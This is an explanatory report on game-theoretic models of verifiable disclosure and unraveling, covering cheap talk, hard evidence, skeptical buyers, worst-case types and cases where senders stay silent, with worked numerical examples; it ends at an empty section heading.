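# Verifiable disclosure and unraveling: can proof make agents honest when their interests differ?

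## Why can agents with opposed interests not simply tell each other the truth?

Verifiable disclosure, a topic in game theory and information economics, concerns situations in which one party knows something another party needs to know, wants that party to believe something in particular, and can prove at least some of its statements. Examples are a firm with audited accounts and a job applicant with a certificate. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom started the modern theory with two papers in 1981. Their central result is that, under certain conditions, a party that can prove what it knows ends up revealing all of it, even though it would often rather keep it back. This section starts with what happens when the parties can talk but cannot prove anything, which shows why the result is surprising at first.

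### A seller who always wants to look better

Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman who displays a chart of lifetime costs. Suppose instead that he has no chart and can offer only his word. The furnace is equally likely to be worth $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000, and only he knows which.

Game theorists call the seller the sender and the buyer the receiver. The seller's private information, here the furnace's true value, is called his type and is usually written t. The buyer starts out believing that each of the three values is equally likely, revises that belief after hearing the seller, and then acts. In the simplest version, his action, a, is an estimate of the furnace's value. The seller wants the estimate to be high whatever the truth is, so his payoff is u(a, t) = a. The buyer wants it to be accurate, so his payoff is v(a, t) = −(a − t)², which falls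 as the estimate moves away from the true value in either direction. The buyer's best estimate is the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. Before anyone speaks, that average is $2,000.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by deviating and the beliefs fit the strategies. Suppose only sellers of $3,000 furnaces say "excellent". For this to be an equilibrium, a buyer who hears "excellent" must believe the furnace is worth $3,000, and sellers must have nothing to gain by saying something else, given that belief.

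If the seller can talk, his messages are cheap talk, meaning that any type can send any message, true or not, without penalty. Suppose that in some equilibrium the word "excellent" led the buyer to a higher estimate than the word "decent". Every seller who would have said "decent" would then say "excellent" instead, and "decent" would drop out of use. Since all sellers would now say "excellent", the buyer would estimate the average value of all their furnaces, $2,000, which was the estimate before anyone spoke. So every message in use must produce the same estimate the buyer would have made if the seller had said nothing.

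A small exception is that owners of the best and worst furnaces could send one message and owners of the middle type another, since both messages would leave the average at $2,000. The buyer would then learn something about the spread of possible values, but he would act exactly as before.

The argument applies well beyond furnaces and squared errors. In *Signaling Games*, a survey of the field, Sobel (2007) states it generally. If all types rank the receiver's possible actions in the same way, the receiver takes only one action in equilibrium, whatever anyone says. When all types send the same message, which is called pooling, the receiver cannot tell them apart. Many ordinary situations fit this condition. Whatever the facts, a lawyer wants the ruling for her client, an entrepreneur wants the money and an applicant wants the job. In *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, the most recent general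 survey of the subject, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) use examples like these to explain why such people need evidence to be believed.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, a working paper by Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), models a harsher case with two rival groups. Each group is either normal, and prefers peace if it feels reassured, or bad, and always attacks. Before the two sides act, a member of one group can send the other a free private message, either dovish or hawkish. Both types want the other side to hold back, the normal group because it wants peace and the bad group because it gains by attacking an opponent who does not strike. Both would therefore send whichever message made restraint more likely, so the other side can't infer the sender's type from the message and has no more reason to hold back.

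Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, remark that people seem to lie less, and to doubt each other less, than game theory suggests. They cite a 1995 bargaining experiment in which subjects who could talk did better than a theoretical upper limit on the gains from trade, and they take this as a sign that some people tell the truth against their own interest. This is a fair objection to using the model to predict what any particular salesman will do, but it is less reassuring to a buyer who cannot tell which salesmen are honest.

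### Who loses when talk fails

This often harms the honest sender rather than the buyer. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, a company called Rayco is about to give Sally one of two jobs. She is equally likely to have high or low ability, and only she knows which. The demanding job suits an able person. The undemanding job suits a less able person, since an able one would get bored and do it badly. In the table, the first number in each cell is Sally's payoff and the second is Rayco's.

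| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, so Rayco learns nothing from what she says and must choose without knowing her type. The demanding job would bring Rayco 0.5 on average and the undemanding one 1.5, so it gives Sally the undemanding job. If Rayco knew her ability, the able Sally would get 2 instead of 0, the less able Sally would still get 1, and Rayco's average would rise from 1.5 to 2. Honesty would make two of the three better off and nobody worse off, but talk alone cannot achieve it. The obstacle is a single payoff, the 2 in the bottom left cell, which tempts a less able Sally to claim high ability.

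The phrase "opposed interests" slightly overstates the conflict between Sally and Rayco, as it does for most buyers and sellers. They disagree only about what Rayco should believe when the truth is unflattering, but that is enough to stop Rayco from trusting what Sally says even when the truth is flattering.

### Three ways to be believed

In Farrell and Rabin's other version of the story, that 2 is a 0, so a less able Sally would find the demanding job miserable. Sally now wants Rayco to know the truth whatever her ability, so she tells it and Rayco believes her. Shared interests are probably the most common route to honesty, but they do not guarantee it, because there is always an equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores everything. Farrell and Rabin call that outcome absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie, which seems right. When interests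 overlap only in part, the speaker can credibly convey part of the truth.

Agents can also make their claims credible through signals that are harder for liars to send. The standard example is Michael Spence's model of education. Suppose one worker produces 2 and another produces 1. A year of study teaches neither of them anything useful, but it takes effort worth 0.5 to the able worker and 1 to the other. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has studied for slightly more than a year, and 1 to everyone else. The less able worker would give up slightly more than 1 to gain 1, so he doesn't study, while the able worker gives up only slightly more than 0.5 for the same gain, so she does. Employers can therefore tell the two apart, and they pay each worker what that worker produces.

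Costly signals are wasteful, since the able worker has spent a year proving something she already knew. Sobel shows that in the standard models, when costly signals separate the types, every type except the lowest ends up worse off than if the receiver had known the truth from the start. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov claim that in their conflict model, an arbitrarily small cost, slightly higher for the worse types, is enough to make the dovish message partly informative. I would not rely on that claim, because in the equilibrium they construct, the sender of a dovish message generally goes on to attack, and a receiver who foresees this should attack too. Their proof that free messages fail does not have this problem.

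The remaining option, and the subject of this report, is to make claims that can be checked. This doesn't require shared interests, and in the simplest models the honest sender gives up nothing by doing it. It does require evidence that a truthful person can produce and a liar cannot.

### What counts as hard evidence

Ben-Porath and colleagues define this precisely. Let T be the set of possible types. For each type t there is a set M(t) of messages that this type is able to send. If the receiver sees a message m, then he knows that the sender is one of the types able to send it:

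t ∈ {t′ : m ∈ M(t′)}

A receiver who sees a message knows that the sender is one of the types that can send it. He knows this however badly she wants to mislead him, because it depends only on what she is able to send. A message is hard evidence when only some types can send it, so that seeing it rules the others out. Cheap talk is the special case in which M(t), the set of messages type t can send, is the same for every type, so no message rules out any type.

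For example, suppose a person either can play the piano (type p) or cannot (type n). She can perform a classical sonata, c, or bang on the keys at random, r. Someone who can play is able to do both, so M(p) = {c, r}, while someone who cannot is only able to bang, so M(n) = {r}. Performing the sonata therefore proves that she can play, but banging proves nothing about her ability because both types can do it.

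A person can therefore prove that she can play the piano, but not that she can't. This asymmetry is common. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, gives the example of a person with $20 in his pocket, who can prove that he has at least $10 by holding it up but can never prove that he has no more. The value of evidence therefore depends on what the sender wants people to believe. A pianist who wants to be hired can prove her ability by playing. A pianist who wants to get out of playing at a wedding will bang on the keys, but so will someone who truly cannot play, so the hosts will learn nothing from hearing either.

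An equivalent description lists the facts that each type can prove. Type p can either prove "I can play" or prove nothing beyond what everybody already knew, while type n can only do the latter. The list must meet two conditions: nobody can prove something false, and any type that a piece of evidence doesn't rule out must be able to produce that evidence too. In the survey's example, a deed with someone's name on it proves that this person has owned a house or obtained a forgery. If forgers exist, the set of types must include them, and the deed does not rule them out.

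In a disclosure game, the sender chooses which hard evidence to show and can withhold evidence but not forge it. Whether withholding helps her depends on what the receiver infers from her silence. The unraveling argument, which Grossman and Milgrom introduced, is about that inference.

### Who does the checking

In the cases so far, the sender holds the evidence and decides whether anyone sees it. In other arrangements, the receiver does the checking. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe this as reversing the property rights over evidence, because the receiver can learn the facts without the sender's consent. The problem is interesting only if checking is costly for the receiver, since otherwise he would always check and nobody would need to report anything.

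A rule for checking reports may work only with commitment, the ability to bind oneself in advance to a rule of action. Suppose a dean has one job slot and several departments want it. The dean can check how much good the slot would do in any department, but checking costs money. In the model the survey describes, the best rule picks a favoured department and a threshold. If no other department reports a value above the threshold, the favoured one gets the slot unchecked. Otherwise the dean checks whichever department reported the highest value, including the favoured one, and gives it the slot if the report was true. No department gains by exaggerating under this rule, so each check only confirms what the dean already believed. A dean who was free to reconsider would therefore skip the check to save money. The departments would expect this and start to exaggerate, so the rule fails without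 commitment.

Punishment for lies that come to light after the claim is a different tool again. Suppose that one kind of person holds document A, another holds document B, and a third holds both, but that there is only time to show one document. The receiver wants to give $1 to the person with both. No single document proves that she has the pair. The receiver can instead ask people what they hold, toss a coin to decide which document to demand from anyone who claims both, pay $1 if that person produces it, and impose a fine of $10 if not. The true holder of both documents always collects her dollar. A person with only one document who tries the same claim has an even chance of winning $1 and an even chance of losing $10, an average loss of $4.50, so he does not try. (With a fair coin, any fine above $1 would do.)

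The survey acknowledges that large fines are unnatural in many settings, even if nobody ever pays them. The threat of a fine also works only if the liar is still around and has something to lose.

In practice, these arrangements overlap. Sobel mentions the framed degree on a doctor's wall, which we treat as hard evidence. It is reliable mostly because a doctor faces large penalties for misrepresenting her credentials, not because a diploma is difficult to print. Much of what passes for proof is likewise only as reliable as the threat of punishment for faking it.

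When agents with different goals fail to be honest with each other, they may need more bandwidth, meaning more messages and more rounds of exchange, or they may need claims that can be checked. The furnace seller's case points firmly to checking, because the argument against trusting his word is the same whether he has two words to choose from or the whole English language. But his case is extreme, and when interests partly overlap, extra rounds of talk or a go-between can make new outcomes possible, as Sobel notes. The piano also shows that some true claims have no proof. Judging how much checking can do that talk cannot therefore takes both theory and evidence about how people, firms, animals and machines behave when proof is available.

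## How does silence force the truth out?

A law against fraud stops a seller from lying but lets her say nothing. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked whether buyers also need a law that makes sellers disclose what they know. Without one, a seller with a poor product might keep quiet and let buyers assume it is average. Grossman showed that this fails if she could have proved the truth at no cost and buyers ask themselves why she didn't.

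### Where the result came from

The idea goes back to Hart and Grossman's *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (1980), which studied takeover bids, in particular the effect of making a bidder state its purpose in buying a company's shares. A year later, Grossman presented his own theorem as a generalization of the 1980 result.

Grossman deliberately chose a hard case. In a market with many sellers the result is fairly obvious, because the good ones will point out that they are good. He therefore assumed a single seller whose buyers have never dealt with her before and never will again, so she has no reputation to protect. In his example, a box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may understate it but not overstate it. If the label reads "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".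 If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

Milgrom (1981) reached the same theorem in *Good News and Bad News*, though his main aim was to define good news mathematically, roughly as evidence that should raise anyone's estimate whatever they believed before. He applied the definition to share prices, incentive pay, auctions and what he called a persuasion game. In that game, a salesman on commission has several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer then decides how many units to order. Grossman and Milgrom each cite an earlier draft of the other's paper, and Milgrom says his argument is essentially Grossman's.

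Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that the truth comes out because interested parties compete to persuade the decision-maker. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated, knows which facts matter and knows what the interested party wants. If he lacks some of this sophistication or knowledge, competition can sometimes make up for it.

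### Five qualities

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Only the seller knows the quality, and the buyer pays a price equal to the quality he expects. The seller can prove the exact quality for free or stay silent.

If every seller stays silent, the price is 3. Sellers of qualities 4 and 5 can get a higher price by proving their quality, so they do. The remaining silent sellers have products worth 2 on average, so the price for silence drops to 2, and the argument repeats.

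| Qualities still silent | Price for silence | Who now gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

Silence now means quality 1, and the seller of quality 1 gets the same price whether she speaks or not.

This usual explanation of unraveling is easy to remember, but it is not quite a proof. It assumes that the buyer keeps paying too much for silence and then lowers the price. It also starts with every seller silent and allows sellers only two options. This leaves open whether the process could settle somewhere else. For example, sellers of qualities 4 and 5 might both say "at least 4" and both receive 4.5.

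### The proof

The proof shows that in any equilibrium, whatever messages the sellers use, each seller must be getting exactly what her product is worth, and it does so without describing any process. Ben-Porath and colleagues' version starts with the best type and works down. It numbers the types from worst to best, t₁ < t₂ < … < t_N, and assumes that each can prove exactly what it is.

In equilibrium, the seller of the best type, t_N, must receive exactly t_N. The buyer never pays her more, because no product is worth more. If he paid her less, she could gain by proving her type and collecting t_N, but in an equilibrium nobody gains by deviating.

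The buyer pays t_N after a message only when he is certain that the seller's type is t_N. His beliefs match the sellers' strategies, so no other type can be sending that message.

A seller of the second-best type, t_N₋₁, is paid at most t_N₋₁, because the buyer knows from her message that she is not the best type. If he paid less, she would prove her type. So he pays exactly t_N₋₁, which means that no lower type can be sending the same message. The same reasoning applies to each type in turn, down to t₁.

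Qualities 4 and 5 cannot share the message "at least 4" at a price of 4.5. The seller of quality 4 would welcome that price, but the seller of quality 5 would lose 0.5, so she would prove her quality and leave the group. The argument starts with the best type because it is the only one that can never gain from a buyer's mistake about its quality. Once the best type has proved its quality, the same is true of the second best.

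The steps are therefore steps in an argument, and no time passes between them. In equilibrium, nobody pays 3, 2 or 1.5 for silence. The sale can be a single transaction between strangers. Grossman stresses that his buyers need no experience of what good and bad sellers tend to say, whereas buyers in Spence's signaling model must know how signals relate to quality. Grossman's buyers must still work out who would gain by keeping quiet, which is demanding.

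Milgrom gives a shorter proof, restated here in terms of prices. No seller gets less than her quality, because she can always prove it. The average price equals the average quality, because for every message the buyer pays the average quality of the sellers who send it. So no seller can get more than her quality either, since that would raise the average price above the average quality. In the example, the five prices must be at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and they must average 3, so they can only be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

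Milgrom notes that one could construct a babbling equilibrium here too, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman doesn't bother to make informative ones. He excludes this by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after any report, even an unexpected one. This requirement is mild because a buyer who sees proof that a product is excellent hurts himself by ordering as if it were average, whereas he loses nothing by ignoring empty words.

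### Assuming the worst

The proof shows that any equilibrium must reveal everything, but not that an equilibrium exists. To construct one, give the buyer skeptical beliefs, meaning that he always assumes the seller is the worst type consistent with what she has shown. If M(t) is the set of messages that type t can send, then after message m he pays

p(m) = min{t : m ∈ M(t)}.

Suppose a seller of quality 3 faces this buyer and can prove any true statement about her quality. If she says nothing, she gets 1, since a seller of quality 1 could also have said nothing. If she proves "at least 2", she gets 2. If she proves "at least 3", "exactly 3" or "either 3 or 5", she gets 3. She can't get more, because any true statement leaves 3 possible. The same reasoning applies to every other seller, so each one rules out every quality below her own. The buyer, who always assumes the worst, is therefore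 right about all of them, so his beliefs fit the sellers' strategies.

There are many such equilibria, because sellers can choose between "at least 3" and "exactly 3". Lipman notes that they all have the same outcome as if the buyer had known the truth from the start.

Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that the buyer is skeptical in every equilibrium of this game, so his skepticism is not an extra assumption about his character. If he paid 2 for silence, the seller of quality 1 would stay silent and collect more than her product is worth, which the proof has already ruled out.

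### How much evidence it takes

Each step of the proof relies only on the seller's ability to prove her exact type. The theorem therefore still holds if every type can prove either exactly what it is or nothing.

The result holds under even weaker assumptions. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the exact condition: each type must be able to prove a claim for which it is the worst case. If the person with $20 in his pocket wants to look rich, he can hold up all of it to prove he has at least $20. A certificate saying that he has at most $20 would be useless to him. The worst type needs no evidence, because it is already the worst case consistent with silence.

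Grossman also considers products whose quality nobody can prove at the time of sale, though everyone can later see whether they work. Say a car is worth $10,000 to its buyer if it runs and $4,000 if it breaks down. A full warranty pays him $6,000 after a breakdown, so he is equally well off however likely a breakdown is. Suppose the seller then proposes to cut the warranty by $1,000 and the price by $200. She gains only if the chance of a breakdown is above one in five, and in that case the buyer loses on average, so he should refuse. Grossman concludes that sellers of every quality will offer the full warranty, as long as buyers can't affect the chance of a breakdown. The buyer never learns how good the car is, but he doesn't need to know. Grossman was surprised that real sellers don't offer warranties more often.

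### Why interests can differ and silence can go unpunished

The buyer learns the truth even though the seller of quality 1 would much prefer that he didn't. Her interests don't have to match his, but he does have to know what she wants. To assume the worst when she is silent, he must know which end of the scale is worst for her to admit, which is why Milgrom and Roberts' conditions include knowledge of the other party's preferences. This is easy when the seller always wants a higher price.

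When the seller stays silent, the skeptical buyer pays 1 because the product is worth 1, not to punish the seller. He would still pay 1 if he reconsidered, so he doesn't need to commit to that price in advance. The dean, by contrast, had to commit to costly checks because he would later want to skip them.

The theorem assumes that sellers can't get away with lying. Grossman supposes that anyone can check a statement for free after the sale, and that buyers treat a seller who won't guarantee her statement as if she had said nothing. Under these assumptions, a disclosure law adds nothing to a law against lying. He thought that very broad disclosure laws could even do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits would bury the important facts under irrelevant ones. But he also urged "extreme caution" about his policy conclusion, because the theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

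### Who gains and who loses

Without evidence, every seller in the example gets 3. With evidence, the seller of quality 5 gains 2 and the seller of quality 4 gains 1. The seller of quality 3 still gets 3, the seller of quality 2 loses 1, and the seller of quality 1 loses 2.

Disclosure is voluntary only in a limited sense. The seller of quality 2 proves her quality because that gets her 2 instead of 1, but she would prefer a world where nobody could prove anything, since she would get 3 there.

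These gains and losses cancel out. A seller who has not yet learned her quality expects an average price of 3 with or without evidence. This is true in general, because the buyer always pays the expected type given the message:

E[p(m)] = E[E(t | m)] = E[t].

A seller who cares only about the average price would therefore pay nothing in advance for the ability to prove her quality. She would want it only after learning that she had a 4 or a 5.

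Disclosure makes the buyer better off if he has to act on his estimate of quality. If his loss is the square of his error, as in the furnace example, it averages (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2 when everyone is silent and zero when everyone discloses. If he only buys one unit at a price equal to its expected quality, he breaks even on average in both cases, and disclosure changes only his risk.

In some cases, proof leaves nobody worse off. A certificate that only able people can earn would give Sally and Rayco the outcome that talk could not. If Sally were less able, she would get the same job as if the certificate didn't exist.

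### What the proof assumed

The theorem relies on all of the following:

- The seller knows her type, and the buyer knows that she knows it.
- Every type has evidence of which it is the worst case, and the buyer knows this. When someone shows him nothing, he can be sure that she had something to show. Milgrom acknowledges that this is extreme, since in effect his buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
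- Nobody can forge evidence.
- Showing evidence and understanding it cost nothing.
- The seller always wants the buyer to think her type is higher, and the buyer knows this.
- Any improvement in the buyer's opinion gets the seller something, however small. If the best type gained nothing by standing out, the first step of the proof would fail.
- The buyer knows the range of possible types, notices when a seller has held something back, and draws the right conclusion.
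- The buyer acts in his own interest on whatever he has seen, and both sides expect him to.

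## When does an agent stay silent although it could prove everything?

Unraveling relies on two assumptions about the seller's motives: that she always wants the buyer to think more highly of her product, and that she always gains something when he does. If either assumption fails, she may stay silent even when proof costs nothing, she can prove any fact, and the buyer knows she has the proof.

### Hide-and-seek

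Suppose a hider is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door, and a seeker may open one of them. The hider wins if the seeker opens the wrong door. Before the seeker chooses, the hider can prove where he is or say nothing.

Unlike the sceptical buyer, the seeker has no worst type to assume. A hider who proves his position always loses. If the seeker takes silence to mean "left", he opens the left door, and a hider on the right wins by keeping quiet. The reverse holds if he takes it to mean "right". If he tosses a coin, a silent hider wins half the time. However the seeker responds to silence, at least one hider does better by keeping quiet, so full disclosure can't be an equilibrium.

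Both hiders stay silent in every equilibrium. If the hider on the left sometimes proved its position, silence would make it more likely that the hider was on the right. The seeker would then respond to silence by opening the door on the right, so the hider on the left would do better by saying nothing.

### Worst-case types

Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, turned this idea into a general test. Write v(s | t) for the payoff of type t when the receiver believes that it is type s. Type t wants to pass for type s if

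v(s | t) > v(t | t).

An arrow from t to s means that type t would rather pass for type s than be recognized as t. A worst-case type of a set is one that no other type in the set wants to pass for, so it has no arrows leading to it from within the set. A receiver who gets a vague message should attribute it to a worst-case type among those able to send it, because then no other type gains by sending it.

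With the five qualities, each quality has an arrow to every higher one, so the lowest quality in any set is its worst case. In hide-and-seek, arrows run both ways between left and right, so the pair has no worst case.

Suppose that each type can prove exactly what it is, and that every set of types that some message leaves open has a worst-case type. Hagenbach and colleagues show that an equilibrium with full disclosure then exists. They also show that every finite set of types has a worst case exactly when the arrows never form a loop. The types in a loop have no worst case among them, since an arrow leads to each one from another type in the loop. Conversely, if a finite set has no worst case, one can start at any type in it and keep following arrows backwards within the set. Because the set is finite, this path must eventually return to a type it has already passed, which makes a loop.

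If there are no loops, one can rank the types so that every arrow points upward. This is the precise sense in which the receiver has to know which way the sender wants to mislead him.

The ranking can also run from extreme to moderate instead of from bad to good. Suppose political candidates stand at −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 on a scale from left to right, and each wants voters to think that he is at 0. Left-wing and right-wing candidates want to mislead voters in opposite directions, but they all want to appear closer to the centre, so voters can treat a silent candidate as an extremist. This fails only if candidates want to appear on the opposite side of the centre. If a candidate at position t most wants to pass for (1 − k)t, the results of Hagenbach and colleagues imply that as long as k is at most 1, there is no loop of candidates who each want to pass for the next. Above 1, as in hide-and-seek,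 a candidate at 2 would rather pass for −2 than be seen as himself, and vice versa.

Earlier work had found conditions that exclude loops, though it did not describe them that way. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) studies agents who can make certifiable statements before they play a game against each other. It gives sufficient conditions for complete revelation, with examples where it occurs and where it doesn't. In one example, rival firms each know only their own costs. Each firm wants its rivals to think its costs are low, because rivals who expect it to produce a lot will produce less themselves. The rivals can therefore assume that a silent firm has high costs.

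In that example, every firm wants to move its rivals' beliefs in the same direction. Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, relaxed this requirement to cover senders whose ideal action depends on their type. Hagenbach and colleagues point out that Seidmann and Winter's conditions imply that no two types want to pass for each other. The conditions also imply that a sender's payoff falls steadily as the receiver's belief moves away from the sender's favourite one. Together, these two properties rule out longer loops, in which A wants to pass for B, B for C and C for A.

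When there is a loop, giving the sender more messages can destroy full disclosure. If the hider had to prove either "left" or "right", the seeker would always find him. The option of saying nothing, which is one more message, protects him. Hagenbach and colleagues show that without loops, extra messages never destroy full disclosure.

Loops don't always prevent full disclosure, because a receiver can sometimes punish silence without attributing it to one particular type. Hagenbach and colleagues imagine an adviser who can prove whether the facts favour policy A or policy B, but who has a hidden preference for one of them. An adviser who likes A and has evidence for B wants to pass for one who likes B and has evidence for A, and vice versa. If the decision-maker attributes silence to either of them, the other gains by staying silent. But he can also consider both equally likely and adopt neither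 policy, a third option that the seeker lacks. He will do so if inaction is at least as good for him as picking a policy at random. If every adviser would rather see the policy they like less than none, silence hurts them all and they disclose everything.

### A job at a fixed wage

With worst-case types, full disclosure is possible but not inevitable. Unraveling starts with the best type, who proves her quality because it gets her a higher price. This step fails in an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, where the employer can decide whether to hire but cannot set the wage.

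Suppose workers of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are equally common, each worker's output equals her quality, and the wage is 2.5. Every worker wants the job. The average worker produces 3, so the employer is willing to hire everyone without proof of quality. A worker of quality 5 could prove her quality, but she would get the same job at the same wage without doing so.

If the employer is sceptical about any message he doesn't expect, all of the following are equilibria.

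| What workers prove | Who gets a job | Employer's average profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody proves anything | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 3, 4 and 5 prove "not 2" | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.6 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 prove "at least 2" | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 |
| 3, 4 and 5 prove "at least 3" | 3, 4, 5 | 0.9 |

Like the furnace buyer, the employer knows which way the applicants want to mislead him. But he can reward proof of high quality only with a job, which the best workers would get without proving anything. Grossman's conclusion that a disclosure law adds nothing to a law against lying therefore doesn't hold here. If workers would otherwise stay silent, a law that made them prove their quality would raise the employer's profit from 0.5 to 0.9 per applicant, and workers of quality 1 and 2 would be worse off.

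The silent equilibrium is fragile, though. Workers of quality 3, 4 and 5 get the job whether or not they prove anything. If they had even a slight preference for telling the whole truth, they would all prove their quality. The remaining workers would produce 1.5 on average, so the employer would turn them away.

### How much can a sender gain by being vague?

Suppose the wage is 3.5 instead. If everyone is silent, nobody gets a job, because the average worker produces only 3. If everyone proves their quality, only workers of quality 4 and 5 get one. But if all workers except those of quality 1 prove only that their quality is at least 2, they produce 3.5 on average, which is just enough for the employer to hire them. Twice as many workers then get a job as under full disclosure, and those of quality 4 and 5 are hired at the same wage either way.

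Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, give two tests for outcomes like this when the receiver has a limited number of actions. Every sender must get at least what she would get by proving her exact type, and each action must be the receiver's best choice on average across the types for which he takes it. Every equilibrium passes both tests, and any outcome that passes them is an equilibrium if it assigns a single action to each type.

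They compare these equilibria with what a sender could get by committing to a disclosure rule before she learned her type. At a wage of 3.5, commitment would add nothing, because workers of quality 5 and 4 produce 1.5 and 0.5 more than the wage, which exactly covers the shortfall of workers of quality 2 and 3. At a wage of 3.4, a little is left over, so the best rule would also get workers of quality 1 hired one time in six. Without commitment, a worker of quality 1 who could get a job by saying something would say it every time, so the average would drop to 3 and the employer would stop hiring.

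This problem disappears when quality varies continuously, because the group can include slightly more or fewer qualities instead of a random fraction of one. Titova and Zhang show that when quality is continuous and the receiver has only two actions, a sender with verifiable messages can do as well as one with commitment.

With three actions, this is no longer always true. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) considers a seller whose product quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The buyer buys nothing if she expects a quality below 1/2, the product alone between 1/2 and 3/4, and the product with an add-on above 3/4. The seller earns p < 1 from the product alone and 1 from the product with the add-on. The paper's solutions give the following average profits.

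| p | Full disclosure | Seller's best equilibrium | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.609 | 0.6125 |

When p is 0.5, the seller's best equilibrium groups qualities between 1/4 and 5/16 with those above 11/16. The average quality in this group is 3/4, so the buyer takes the bundle. If she had known the quality was 0.3, she would have bought nothing.

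When p is 0.6, a seller who could commit to a rule would do best to sell the product alone at every quality from about 0.17 to 0.83. But without commitment, a seller with quality 0.8 would break this rule, because he could prove his quality and sell the bundle. In equilibrium the middle group can't extend above 3/4, which costs the seller very little.

Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in all three cases, so the table shows a range of possible outcomes, not a forecast. Shishkin and colleagues contrast this with Milgrom's buyer, who can purchase any fraction of the product and so buys a little more each time his opinion of it improves a little.

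### When the listener sets the terms

The employer's response is too rigid to reward proof, but a very flexible response can cause the same problem. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies a buyer who knows what a product is worth to her and can prove it to a seller, who then sets a price that she can accept or refuse. If she proves that the product is worth $80 to her, he uses that proof to charge her $80, and she gains nothing from buying.

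Suppose the buyer's value for the product is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $100, and the product costs the seller nothing. If the buyer stays silent, the seller charges $50 and sells half the time. He earns $25 on average and she gains $12.50. If she proves her exact value, he charges that amount, so he earns $50 on average and she gains nothing.

The buyer can do better by disclosing a range. Suppose buyers prove that their value is "between $50 and $100", "between $25 and $50", "between $12.50 and $25", and so on. The seller's best price is always the bottom of the range, so he always makes a sale. He now earns about $33.33 on average and she gains about $16.67, so both do better than when she stays silent. This is an equilibrium if he responds to any unexpected message by charging the highest value consistent with it. The buyer with that value is the worst-case type here,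 since no buyer wants to be mistaken for someone who would pay more.

Many other equilibria exist. The seller can ignore what he hears and earn $25, and together he and the buyer can't gain more than $50. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris showed in 2015 that with commitment, any division within these limits is possible as long as the buyer doesn't lose. Ali and colleagues show that voluntary disclosure can support practically all of these divisions, so the buyer's average gain could be anything from nothing to $25.

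They prove this for a broad class of cases in which the sender never does better by proving her exact type than by leaving the receiver uncertain, and in which every message has a worst-case type. In one such case, an official can veto a budget increase. If his ideal increase is $3 million, he would accept anything up to $6 million rather than get no increase. A proposer who knew this and always wanted a larger budget would ask for $6 million, leaving the official no better off than with no increase. Matthews (1989) found that cheap talk can sort such officials into at most two groups. Evidence can sort them into many more, even though none of them reveals everything.

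In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that customers who were free to disclose their results would in effect be forced to. Ali and colleagues find that allowing disclosure can leave customers better or worse off on average, depending on which equilibrium arises.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Once the best types no longer have to break away, choosing among equilibria requires another criterion. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, propose one for senders who want the same thing whatever their type. They reject an equilibrium if some group of types could announce a joint change of message that only they are able and willing to join, and all of them would gain if the receiver understood who they were. In the equilibria that survive, one group gets the highest payoff any group can get in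 equilibrium, then the remaining types form a group in the same way, and so on. When the price equals expected quality, this reproduces unraveling, since quality 5 separates first, then quality 4.

In one example, a centrist incumbent learns whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the voter better, each with equal probability. He can prove which one or stay silent, and he only wants to stay in office. The better-suited challenger is worth 1 to the voter, the other 0 and the incumbent 0.9. If he stays silent and she infers nothing from his silence, she re-elects him. There are also equilibria in which she always learns the truth, because she treats silence as strong evidence that, say, the left-wing challenger suits her better. She has no good reason to do so, since he has the same motive for silence in both cases. He could announce that he would stay silent whatever the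 facts were, and she should believe him, which rules out every equilibrium except the silent one.

The outcome that is best for the sender on average can fail the test. In another example, the receiver values high quality but responds badly to learning a second, irrelevant trait. The sender's average payoff is highest when every type stays silent, which gives each type about 0.71. But high-quality types can get 1 by proving their quality without revealing the trait, so they don't stay silent. Full disclosure also fails, because it would give high-quality types −1.

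For the job at a fixed wage, the test rules out none of the four outcomes in the table. Workers who already have jobs gain nothing by joining a new announcement, so the employer would attribute it to workers without jobs and turn them away. In some other games, no equilibrium passes the test. Gieczewski and Titova show that this can happen with as few as three types.

### Opposition and direction

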